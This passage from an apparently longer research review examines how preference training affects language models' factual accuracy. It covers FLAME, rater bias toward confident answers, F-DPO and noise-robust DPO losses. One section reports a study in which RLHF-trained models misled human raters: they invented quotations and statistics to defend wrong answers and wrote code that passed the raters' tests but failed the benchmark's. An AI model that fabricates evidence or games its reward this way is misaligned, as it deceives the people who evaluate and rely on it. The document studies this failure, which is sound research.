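The two rows for Wikipedia text are the closest test of Lin and colleagues' explanation. The researchers treated all the Wikipedia text as true, so the probe could help only by choosing among true claims. Keeping the claims that the probe classified as true, based on the model's activations, gained 12 points. The model's own answers also did better when filtered with the probe than with Wikipedia, even though the probe let through more errors. Results for book plots and medical terms mostly followed the same pattern.

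Along with these gains, the Mistral model wrote far less. It went from 63 claims per biography to about 10, and it declined to write 29% of the biographies, up from 1%. Keeping a random selection of claims from the model's own answers also raised precision to 53.4%, so much of the improvement over the untrained model came from writing less. The evidence for the advantage of familiar text over unfamiliar text is stronger, because the trained models wrote biographies of similar length. Wee (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, found a similar effect in a small model, which gave more wrong answers after training on a larger model's output than after training on its own.

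The evidence for SFT is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for DPO still comes largely from the FLAME pilot, a single comparison on one 7B model. Gekhman and colleagues mention that their findings may apply to DPO but leave this to future work.

Research on models that describe images offers a mathematical reason to avoid outside answers in DPO. Both *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) and *P²-DPO* (2026) point out that if the reference model almost never produces the chosen answer, a tiny rise in that answer's probability makes its ratio in the DPO loss enormous. The loss on that pair then falls close to zero, and the updates shrink with it. This could explain why a model fails to learn from outside answers, but not why the FLAME model became 12 points worse, since such small updates would have left it roughly unchanged.

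Later work on accuracy has kept to the safer method of building preference pairs from the model's own sampled answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), for example, builds its 3,700 DPO pairs this way.

### Sorting prompts into factual and non-factual

A general assistant also has to write stories and give advice, and a fact-checker is of little use for these tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore sorted the prompts before applying their method to Llama-2-70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. They then used the fine-tuned model to classify each prompt by whether answering it required factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It classed 1,013 prompts as factual, including a request for a brief history of coffee, and 2,187 as non-factual, including a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The sorting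 was imperfect. For example, the model classed a cubic equation as factual.

To train a second version of the SFT model, the researchers kept the human answers to non-factual prompts but replaced the human answer to each factual prompt with ten answers from the base model. This raised FActScore on biographies from 44.7 to 49.5 and cut false claims from 26.8 to 19.5. They hadn't selected the base model's answers for accuracy, so the improvement fits the idea that unfamiliar facts in the human answers had made the first version less accurate. But the human answers may also have differed in length and style.

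For DPO, the SFT model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further prompts. It also rated them from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the instruction, so this stage used no human preferences. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers formed an instruction-following pair. For factual prompts, an automatic fact-checker scored the same four answers, and the most and least accurate formed a second pair. Lin and colleagues discarded this second pair if the instruction ratings of its two answers differed by more than half a point, which kept the accuracy pairs from rewarding answers that were much more or less helpful.

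The fact-checker agreed only weakly with human annotators on how many errors answers contained. The rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Pairing only the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers makes a wrong order less likely, but the fact-checker may still have mislabelled many pairs.

Sorting the prompts mainly protected helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues made accuracy pairs from all prompts instead, FActScore on biographies was slightly higher (46.8 against 45.0), but the win rate against a model trained only on instruction-following pairs fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. They also tried sorting individual sentences so that the checker would skip remarks such as "Of course". This lowered FActScore to 42.9, probably because the sorting was unreliable. For example, it exempted from checking the factual claim that the Commodore 128 succeeded the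 Commodore 64.

### Accuracy pairs against instruction-following pairs

The 70B experiments show the effect of each kind of pair, alone and combined. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to the baseline's across 805 general prompts. The baseline is the model trained with DPO on instruction-following pairs alone. The other columns give results for the 183 biographies.

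| Llama-2-70B model | Win rate | FActScore | Correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| + DPO, instruction-following pairs | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| + DPO, accuracy pairs | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| + DPO, both kinds | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| SFT with own answers to factual prompts | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| + DPO, instruction-following pairs | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 |
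| + DPO, both kinds | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat (RLHF) | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 / 43.6 |

Training on instruction-following pairs made the biographies 22% longer and added 8.2 false claims and 3.5 correct ones to each. The model evidently rated detailed answers higher, as human raters often do.

DPO on accuracy pairs alone reduced false claims to 23.9 per biography, but correct claims also fell by 1.3. The win rate was 40.8%, compared with 27.1% for the SFT model before DPO, so the accuracy pairs also improved the assistant's general answers, though less than the instruction-following pairs did. Part of this improvement may be due to length, since answers to general prompts became 29% longer.

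Training on both kinds of pair preserved the win rate. With 805 comparisons, chance alone moves a win rate by nearly two points, so 51.7% is not meaningfully different from 50%. But on biographies, the combination only limited the increase in false claims, which still rose from 26.8 before DPO to 30.3. It worked better on the 241 factual prompts among the 805, where it reduced false claims per answer from 34.6 with instruction-following pairs alone to 28.7 and left correct claims almost unchanged.

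The full FLAME recipe changes both the SFT answers and the DPO pairs. It scored 47.9 on biographies, against 42.3 for the standard recipe. The new SFT answers accounted for 4.0 points of this 5.6-point gain, and adding accuracy pairs accounted for 1.6. On the 241 factual prompts, the SFT answers added 2.3 points and the accuracy pairs added 4.8, so a developer who looked only at biographies would underestimate what the pairs contribute.

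None of these models matched the base model, which scored 53.1 on biographies when given five examples in its prompt. The standard training to turn it into an assistant lowered its score by nearly 11 points, and FLAME recovered about half of that loss. The gains didn't extend to short answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 69.1% with FLAME and 69.3% without it.

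### 3,315 pairs or 5,126

Starting from the standard SFT model, Lin and colleagues made 3,315 accuracy pairs by taking the most and least accurate of the four answers to each factual prompt. They then tried using every pair among the four whose accuracy scores differed by at least 0.2, which gave 5,126 pairs.

| Accuracy pairs | Number | FActScore | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least accurate answer | 3,315 | 44.9 | 51.7% |
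| All pairs with a clear gap | 5,126 | 45.0 | 50.7% |

Using 55% more pairs changed the result by 0.1 points over 183 biographies. Lin and colleagues report no error bars, but a difference that small is negligible.

The extra pairs reused the same answers, as Tian and colleagues' overlapping pairs did. If four biographies have precision of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, pairing the first with the last already trains the model to prefer the first to the last. The other pairs mostly add the order of the answers in between. Pairs from thousands of new prompts might have helped more, so the result doesn't show that 3,315 pairs are enough.

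Both runs also trained for 500 steps of 64 pairs. If accuracy pairs made up half of these, as Lin and colleagues' description suggests, the model went through the smaller set nearly five times and the larger one about three times. The experiment tests the effect of variety at a fixed training length, but it doesn't show how soon a small set would start to cause overfitting if training continued.

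### DPO as a stand-in for RLHF

Lin and colleagues say they use DPO as a substitute for reinforcement learning, and they ran no experiment with PPO. The only RLHF model in their tables is Llama-2-Chat, which had the highest win rate and the lowest FActScore, with 43.6 false claims per biography. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that standard alignment encourages hallucination, but Meta trained Llama-2-Chat on its own unpublished data, so the low score can't be attributed to the algorithm. DPO on instruction-following pairs also increased false claims, and a preference for detailed answers could account for both results.

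FLAME also tests adding the accuracy score to the instruction rating and choosing pairs by the total. This gave 6,340 pairs, a FActScore of 45.1 and a win rate of 50.1%. The paper suggests that PPO could use such a combined score as its reward, but doesn't test this.

In the pilot, a retrieval-assisted biography became the preferred answer. That couldn't happen during PPO, which is online and so trains on the model's own answers. However, the earlier SFT data could still introduce unfamiliar facts, and a reward model that gives higher scores to specific detail could still lead the model to invent it.

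## What human raters miss when they judge accuracy

Automatic checkers supplied the accuracy labels in the Stanford and FLAME experiments. When human raters supply the labels, what a model learns about truth depends on how often the raters prefer the more accurate of two answers.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this on pairs whose correct order they knew. They had GPT-4o mini write two long answers to each factual prompt, planted errors in one of them, and showed the pairs to three people without special expertise. The raters called 18% of the pairs ties. When they did choose, they picked the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time. Out of 100 ratings, that makes about 63 right, 19 wrong and 18 ties. A developer who threw away the ties would train on data in which nearly one label in four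 favours the less accurate answer. (The true share may be a little lower, since GPT-4o mini could have made mistakes of its own in the other answer.)

### Confident wording hides errors

Tone is one reason for such mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They added a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use complex or very simple language. Crowdworkers hired through Prolific then marked which of the 1,500 answers contained factual errors. The researchers checked 300 answers more carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates.

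| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Even if every answer the crowdworkers marked as wrong did contain an error, they caught only about a fifth of the faulty answers written without an instruction, less than a tenth of the faulty assertive answers and just over half of the faulty cautious ones. They marked cautious answers as wrong three times as often as assertive ones, although the cautious answers contained errors half as often. The cautious answers were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had no clear effect on the crowdworkers' judgement.

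The 300 answers were spread over five styles, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 answers. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore only two or three answers, which is too few to show that assertive answers are less accurate. The gap between the researchers and the crowd is much too large to be explained by the small sample. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

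The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check each pair for seven types of error.

### What an overall preference records

Developers who collect preference pairs usually ask only which answer is better, and the responses reveal even less about accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in 900 texts, while a different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. A regression estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and errors in repeating information from the prompt lowered it much less.

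Crowdworkers also marked the errors, and since they miss many factual errors, the regression probably understates how much people dislike the errors they notice. This does little to help training, because an error that nobody notices can't lower a rating.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. The researchers leave open whether assertiveness raises the ratings, since good answers may simply sound more assured. The cautious answers got the worst ratings, but the instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would have lowered the ratings whatever the tone.

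### Raters' errors after RLHF

If people reward confident errors, a model trained on their approval might learn to produce them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers before and after PPO training.

The first task was reading comprehension. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and generated an argument for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote short programs. Raters had ten minutes to judge each program and could use a tool to run their own tests.

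Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models, and the other on people's judgements of arguments in this same task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, which is roughly how their raters checked programs.

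| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the second row, the raters ended up less accurate than chance, though Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, which adds some errors on correct answers.

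After RLHF, the reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. When asked about open-access journals, the model defended a wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also made up evidence before RLHF, but raters found it less convincing, and some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. The programs became harder to read after training, and some passed every test the raters wrote but failed most of the benchmark's tests.

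The programming result partly follows from the experiment's design, because the reward and the raters' judgments both depended on simple tests. The reading results are better evidence about human preferences.

### Were the raters unskilled, hurried or badly paid?

A few bad raters don't explain the average increase in error rates that Wen and colleagues found. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming. The researchers had also trained 45 people for the reading task and dismissed ten, including those who agreed blindly with the model, and they kept only ten of the 20 programmers.

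Pay and effort don't explain them either. Raters on the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the model's programs after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 before).

The objection about time is harder to answer. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Raters had to skim the passage and rely on the argument, which training had made more persuasive. The benchmark's answer key comes from groups of people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues reply that short limits are common practice, and acknowledge that they didn't vary the raters' ability. The objection is weakened somewhat by the fact that the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit,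 and raters still approved 24 points more of the wrong answers after training. Giving labellers more time may therefore not be enough to stop a model from learning to mislead hurried readers.

Wen and colleagues also trained both models with the true answer key as the reward. Correctness then improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning alone. They didn't test DPO, which could learn the same faults from the same preferences.

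### Three raters can agree on a falsehood

Developers often check the quality of their labels by measuring how often raters agree, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Suppose three raters compare these answers to a question about Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth:

- "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951."
- "I believe he was born in 1955, but I'm not certain."

None of the three raters looks up the year, and they all choose the first answer because it sounds more knowledgeable. They agree unanimously but are all wrong, since the year was 1955. A majority vote makes the false answer the chosen one, and adding 30 more raters of the same kind wouldn't help.

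Voting works when raters make mistakes for unrelated reasons. If each of three raters is wrong on 30% of pairs, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on

3 · 0.3² · 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

of them. If the same confident tone misleads all three on the same pairs, the majority is wrong on 30%, exactly as often as one rater alone. More raters reduce label noise, which is random error, but they can't remove label bias, which is error that favours one kind of answer.

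People can also agree on which answer is better without agreeing on the facts. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's responses to 70 queries about drugs. Three evaluators, one beginner, one advanced and one expert, preferred the physician's response in 207 of 210 judgements. But the beginner found factual errors in 32 of ChatGPT's responses, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.94 for the preferences and 0.49 for the errors. The preferences may well have all been right, but preference pairs would not record the errors the evaluators disagreed on.

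### Doctors, fact-checkers and first-pass raters

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) compared several groups of raters on 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers first checked the answers section by section. GPT-5 then searched the same sections for errors. Two further groups, hired through Prolific, reviewed 834 sections, almost all of them in dispute. General practitioners, paid $130 an hour, judged from their own knowledge and the earlier reviewers' comments. People who had passed a fact-checking test, paid $30 an hour, also had to find a source.

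| Raters compared | Agreement on whether a section has an error |
|---|---|
| Two first-pass raters | 85% |
| Two doctors | 81% |
| Two fact-checkers | 67% |
| A doctor and a fact-checker | 73% |

The first-pass raters agreed most often, yet each caught only about 21% of the sections the doctors judged faulty and 20% of those the fact-checkers judged faulty. They agreed so often mostly because they flagged few sections, about one in ten on average. Two people flagging sections at random at that rate would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of all sections. The raters' alpha was just 0.15. The doctors and fact-checkers saw mainly disputed sections, so their lower agreement doesn't mean they were less careful.

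Using rater agreement as the standard can make a good checker look useless. All first-pass raters on a section agreed in 1,339 cases, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of these. Only 2% of GPT-5's error reports were correct when judged against those labels, compared with 90% when judged against the labels that included the doctors' verdicts.

These figures probably overstate how much the first-pass raters overlooked. Those raters had instructions not to verify citations, while the doctors could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. The doctors also saw the comments from GPT-5 and the first-pass raters, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. The errors weren't all trivial, though. In 35% of their initial judgements, before reading any comments, the doctors found incorrect information that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

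### What improves the labels, and what it costs

Among the first-pass raters, medical professionals caught 12% of the faulty sections, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. The students and researchers had to find at least one reference for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. The groups rated different sections, which Cecil and Freedman hadn't assigned at random, so this is only weak evidence that looking things up matters more than medical expertise.

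Giving raters the relevant passage makes judging accuracy much easier. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two new annotators labelled 50 claims using the same passages as the original annotators, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of the claims. This shows that people read a given passage in the same way, so if the passage is wrong or irrelevant, they will agree on the wrong label.

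Raters also find errors when marking individual claims or sections that they miss when judging the whole answer. In Cecil and Freedman's study, raters most often rated short answers "fully accurate" overall even when every section contained an error. Even a checklist may help a little. In the work by Hosking and colleagues, people who had to mark specific errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than the scores of people who gave only an overall rating.

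Experts also need evidence to judge accuracy well. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in long research reports on their own subjects. The specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the hidden claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds, in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents. They also had more time and further chances to reconsider, so some of the gain may not come from the agents' evidence.

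A drawback of AI help is that people may simply adopt the AI's verdicts. In *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, people judged claims from before GPT-4o's training cut-off. The least accurate of four education groups scored 58.3% unaided and 79.3% with GPT-4o's help, barely more than the 78% GPT-4o scored alone. The most accurate group went from 73.0% to 85.0%, so its members evidently did more than adopt GPT-4o's verdicts. A developer could also replace human raters with AI. On the pairs with planted errors, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o with a simple prompt chose correctly 63% of the time, and 81% with a web-search tool, slightly better than their human raters.

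Careful expert labels are expensive. Two doctors checking health claims for *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) took about six minutes per claim, which cost $13 at $130 an hour. They agreed on only 69% of the claims they checked for factual precision. Having one doctor check an answer with 20 claims would take two hours and cost $260, compared with about $4 for each short biography that Min and colleagues had checked. A preference pair of two 20-claim answers would cost $520. The smaller FLAME set of accuracy pairs has 3,315 pairs, and labeling that many would cost about $1.7 million with only one doctor checking each answer.

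It is cheaper to have ordinary raters and an automatic checker look for possible errors and to pay experts only for the disputed cases. Cecil and Freedman did this, and their doctors had to review 834 of more than 2,000 sections that made claims. However, an error that both the first-pass raters and the checker miss usually won't reach an expert, and raters are especially likely to miss confident falsehoods.

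## Training on wrong labels: the F-DPO experiments

Most developers can't afford careful expert checking, so they train on preference labels that contain errors. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong, but even more on whether the errors favour one kind of answer.

### Random errors weaken the signal, biased errors reverse it

Suppose labels from careful checkers would favour the accurate answer over a false one in 95% of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model this corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Now flip 20% of the labels at random. The accurate answer keeps 80% of its wins and gains 20% of its losses, so it wins

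0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 77%

of the time, and the gap shrinks to log(0.77/0.23) = 1.21. The gap is less than half as large, but it is still positive, so training still favours the accurate answer. More generally, if the accurate answer should win a share p of comparisons and a share ε of labels flips at random, its new share p′ satisfies

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε) · (p − ½)

Its lead over 50% gets smaller but never changes sign as long as ε is below one half.

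Biased errors can reverse the sign of the gap between the accurate and false answers. If raters prefer a confident false answer to the accurate one 60% of the time, the gap becomes log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and training favours the false answer. Collecting more labels from the same raters only makes the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

In theory, DPO and RLHF learn the same gaps from the same labels. The table shows their shared optimum for the earlier example of Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, again at β = 0.5.

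| Labels | Accurate answer wins | Learned gap | Odds of "Paris" to "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 1 to 2 |
| Careful | 95% | 2.94 | 180 to 1 |
| 20% flipped at random | 77% | 1.21 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Biased towards confidence | 40% | −0.41 | 1 to 4.5 |

An overall error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The raters Findeis and colleagues tested chose the answer with planted errors in 23% of their decisions. If they erred equally often on every kind of pair, every gap would stay positive. But the rate would also be 23% if the false answer sounded more confident in 30% of the pairs, and the raters erred on 60% of those and 7% of the rest. A model trained on those labels would learn to prefer confident falsehoods.

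Some systematic errors, such as those made when raters favor whichever answer appears first, do no more harm than random ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that label errors whose rate depends on the order of the two answers are equivalent to random flips at a single rate. The proof assumes that the order is arbitrary, so it doesn't cover errors caused by an answer's tone.

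### Swapping the labels and adding a margin

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, by Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto and two universities, introduced a method for correcting such labels. They call it F-DPO, for factuality-aware DPO. Each answer gets a second label, h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. The difference within a pair is

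Δh = h_l − h_w

If Δh is −1, the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, so F-DPO swaps them. For example, if a confident "Beijing" was chosen over a hesitant "Paris", "Paris" becomes the chosen answer. If both answers have the same label, F-DPO keeps the original preference, so it still trains the model to prefer one false answer to another, or one true answer to another.

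F-DPO also changes the loss. Let m be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, so that ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(βm). F-DPO minimises

L = −log σ( β · (m − λ·Δh) )

After the swap, Δh is 1 when only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise. The margin λ therefore affects only pairs that differ in factuality. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100 in their main experiments.

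A margin of 100 is very large. In ordinary DPO, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the preference. With β = 0.1, for example, this factor is 0.007 at m = 50, but adding the margin raises it to 0.993. Training therefore keeps pushing the answers in a pair with one factual answer apart long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

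F-DPO depends on correct factuality labels. If the labeller marks a false answer as factual and a true one as hallucinated, F-DPO treats the false answer as the preferred one and trains on the pair more strongly than ordinary DPO would.

### Where the factuality labels came from

The preference pairs came from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons that people and models had judged. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled every answer for factuality. Its prompt defined an answer as hallucinated if it was false, vague, incomplete or unverifiable, so a short true answer could get the same label as an invented one.

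Chaduvula and colleagues also had a language model add two or three subtle errors to correct answers while keeping the text fluent and confident. The wrong answer in these synthetic pairs sounds about as good as the right one, so the model being trained can't learn to tell them apart by tone alone.

The final dataset contains 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them only the chosen answer is factual, in 15,000 both answers are, and in 10,000 neither is. These counts describe the data after swapping, so they don't show how many of the original preferences favoured the hallucinated answer.

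### Results for seven models

The researchers trained seven open chat models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10 for factuality. The hallucination rate here is the share of answers that scored below 5, rather than the share of false claims.

| Model | Hallucination rate: base | Standard DPO | F-DPO | Factuality score: base | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
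|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 7.80 | 7.90 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 5.26 | 6.14 | 7.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 6.95 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 6.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 5.01 | 5.02 | 5.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 8.00 | 8.04 | 8.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 7.50 | 7.10 | 7.30 |

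Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO on all seven, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training. Some differences are tiny, such as F-DPO's improvement over the base version of Gemma-2-9B. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test answers, so that improvement would amount to two answers. The larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with three random seeds, the average rate was 41.3% with standard DPO and 29.2% with F-DPO, with standard errors below one percentage point.

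Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the harm from standard DPO to preferences for fluent, confident falsehoods. Another possible cause is that all seven models learned from the same stored answers, most of which they hadn't written. The FLAME pilot found that training a model to prefer outside answers can make it less accurate.

### How much did correcting the labels help?

The best evidence about wrong labels is a test that applied standard DPO to the pairs both before and after swapping. The answers and the algorithm were the same, and only the order of the misordered pairs changed. The researchers also ran the margin on the original and the swapped pairs. The resulting hallucination rates were:

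| Model | Standard DPO, original labels | Standard DPO, swapped labels | Margin, original labels | Margin, swapped labels (F-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Correcting the labels lowered the rate on every model, by 2 to 6 points. The margin helped more on four of the five, and the combination was best on those four. (With the margin and original labels, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B have identical figures for hallucination rate, factuality score and win rate, which may be a copying error.)

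The margin may also have protected against wrong labels. Without the swap, Δh is −1 for a misordered pair, so the loss adds 100 to m instead of subtracting it. At β = 0.1, this cuts the initial update from such a pair to less than a ten-thousandth of its usual size. If the researchers used the formula unchanged, the runs with the margin and original labels learned little from the misordered pairs and trained harder on the correctly ordered ones. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of label correction from that of the extra weight on factual differences.

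Training on more than half of the corrected pairs brought little further benefit. Qwen2.5-14B had a hallucination rate of 5.0% when trained on a quarter of the data, about 11,000 pairs, and 1.2% when trained on either half or all of it. The factuality score rose slightly, from 8.73 with half the data to 8.86 with all of it.

Dropping the 10,000 pairs with two hallucinated answers raised the factuality score of four of the five models but lowered the hallucination rate of only two. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that keeping the pairs works better, citing Qwen2.5-14B, whose hallucination rate was 0.8% with them and 2.4% without. These results don't clearly support including pairs from which the model can only learn to prefer one false answer to another.

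### The same judge made the labels and graded the answers

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and scored the test answers, as FActScore did in the Stanford experiment. It used different prompts for the two tasks but didn't look anything up, so a model could score well by repeating myths that GPT-4o-mini treats as true. Human annotators checked a sample of the scores and agreed with them fairly well (a correlation of 0.8), so the scores are meaningful. But the correlation alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from fewer false claims.

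Some of F-DPO's gain in factuality score may come from refusals. One prompt asks for an exaggerated, urgent introduction to a guide for breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with standard DPO complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Chaduvula and colleagues take this as a sign that training for factuality also improves safety, but it means their factuality score can rise without the model becoming more accurate.

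The large gains mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, scored by the same judge. Before training, Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of 1.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.4% on the researchers' own test set. F-DPO raised the AlpacaEval rate to 3.0%. Across the seven models, F-DPO reduced the rate in four and increased it in three, mostly by less than a percentage point. Six of the seven still had a lower rate with F-DPO than with standard DPO. The accuracy gains on the original test set therefore don't carry over reliably to ordinary requests, although most of the models had little room to improve.

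The strongest support comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose multiple-choice version can be scored without a judge. On 500 questions, Qwen2.5-14B ranked the true answer first 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. A second measure, which allows several true answers, rose from 35.7% to 53.1% with F-DPO and hardly changed with standard DPO. The researchers report TruthfulQA results for only one of their seven models, and choosing a true answer from a list is easier than writing one without errors.

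### Losses that allow for random flips

F-DPO needs a factuality label for every answer. Other methods only assume that labellers make a certain share of random mistakes. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two such losses. Let L(w,l) be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled, and L(l,w) the loss with the two answers swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes them:

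(1 − ε) · L(w,l) + ε · L(l,w)

Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the swapped loss instead:

[ (1 − ε) · L(w,l) − ε · L(l,w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

In the example with 20% random flips, cDPO trains the model as if the accurate answer had won 0.8 · 0.77 + 0.2 · 0.23 = 66% of comparisons. This shrinks the gap again, from 1.21 to 0.67. cDPO makes the model less likely to become overconfident about wrong labels, but it doesn't recover the original preference. Robust DPO trains the model as if the accurate answer had won (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 95% of comparisons, which restores the gap of 2.94.

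Robust DPO learns more strongly from every pair, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct pairs to outweigh them. Under simplifying assumptions, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that with a flip rate of ε, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, or 2.8 times as many with 20% flips and 25 times as many with 40%. It also requires knowing the flip rate. The researchers assume this is known and below one half, but in practice a developer would have to estimate it.

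If the errors are biased, the same correction makes things worse. When raters prefer a confident false answer 60% of the time, the accurate answer wins 40%. Robust DPO set for 20% random flips would adjust that 40% to (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6 = 33%, and the gap would move from −0.41 to −0.69. The preference labels alone don't show that the majority is wrong, so a developer needs outside information about truth, such as F-DPO's factuality labels, to reverse the preference.

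Even for random flips, results differ on how much these losses help. *ROPO* (2024) reports that flipping 20% of labels lowered DPO's win rate by up to 14.4 points, and that neither cDPO nor rDPO consistently protected against the noise. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% reduced the share of test pairs that DPO ranked correctly from 63.6% to 55.2%, not far above chance, and cDPO did almost the same. *CompassDPO* (2026) found on safety data that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline but still performed noticeably worse at higher flip rates. By contrast, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that DPO's win rate on a planning task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as flips rose from 10% to 30%. On the same task, cDPO scored about 9 to 10 points lower than DPO at every flip rate.

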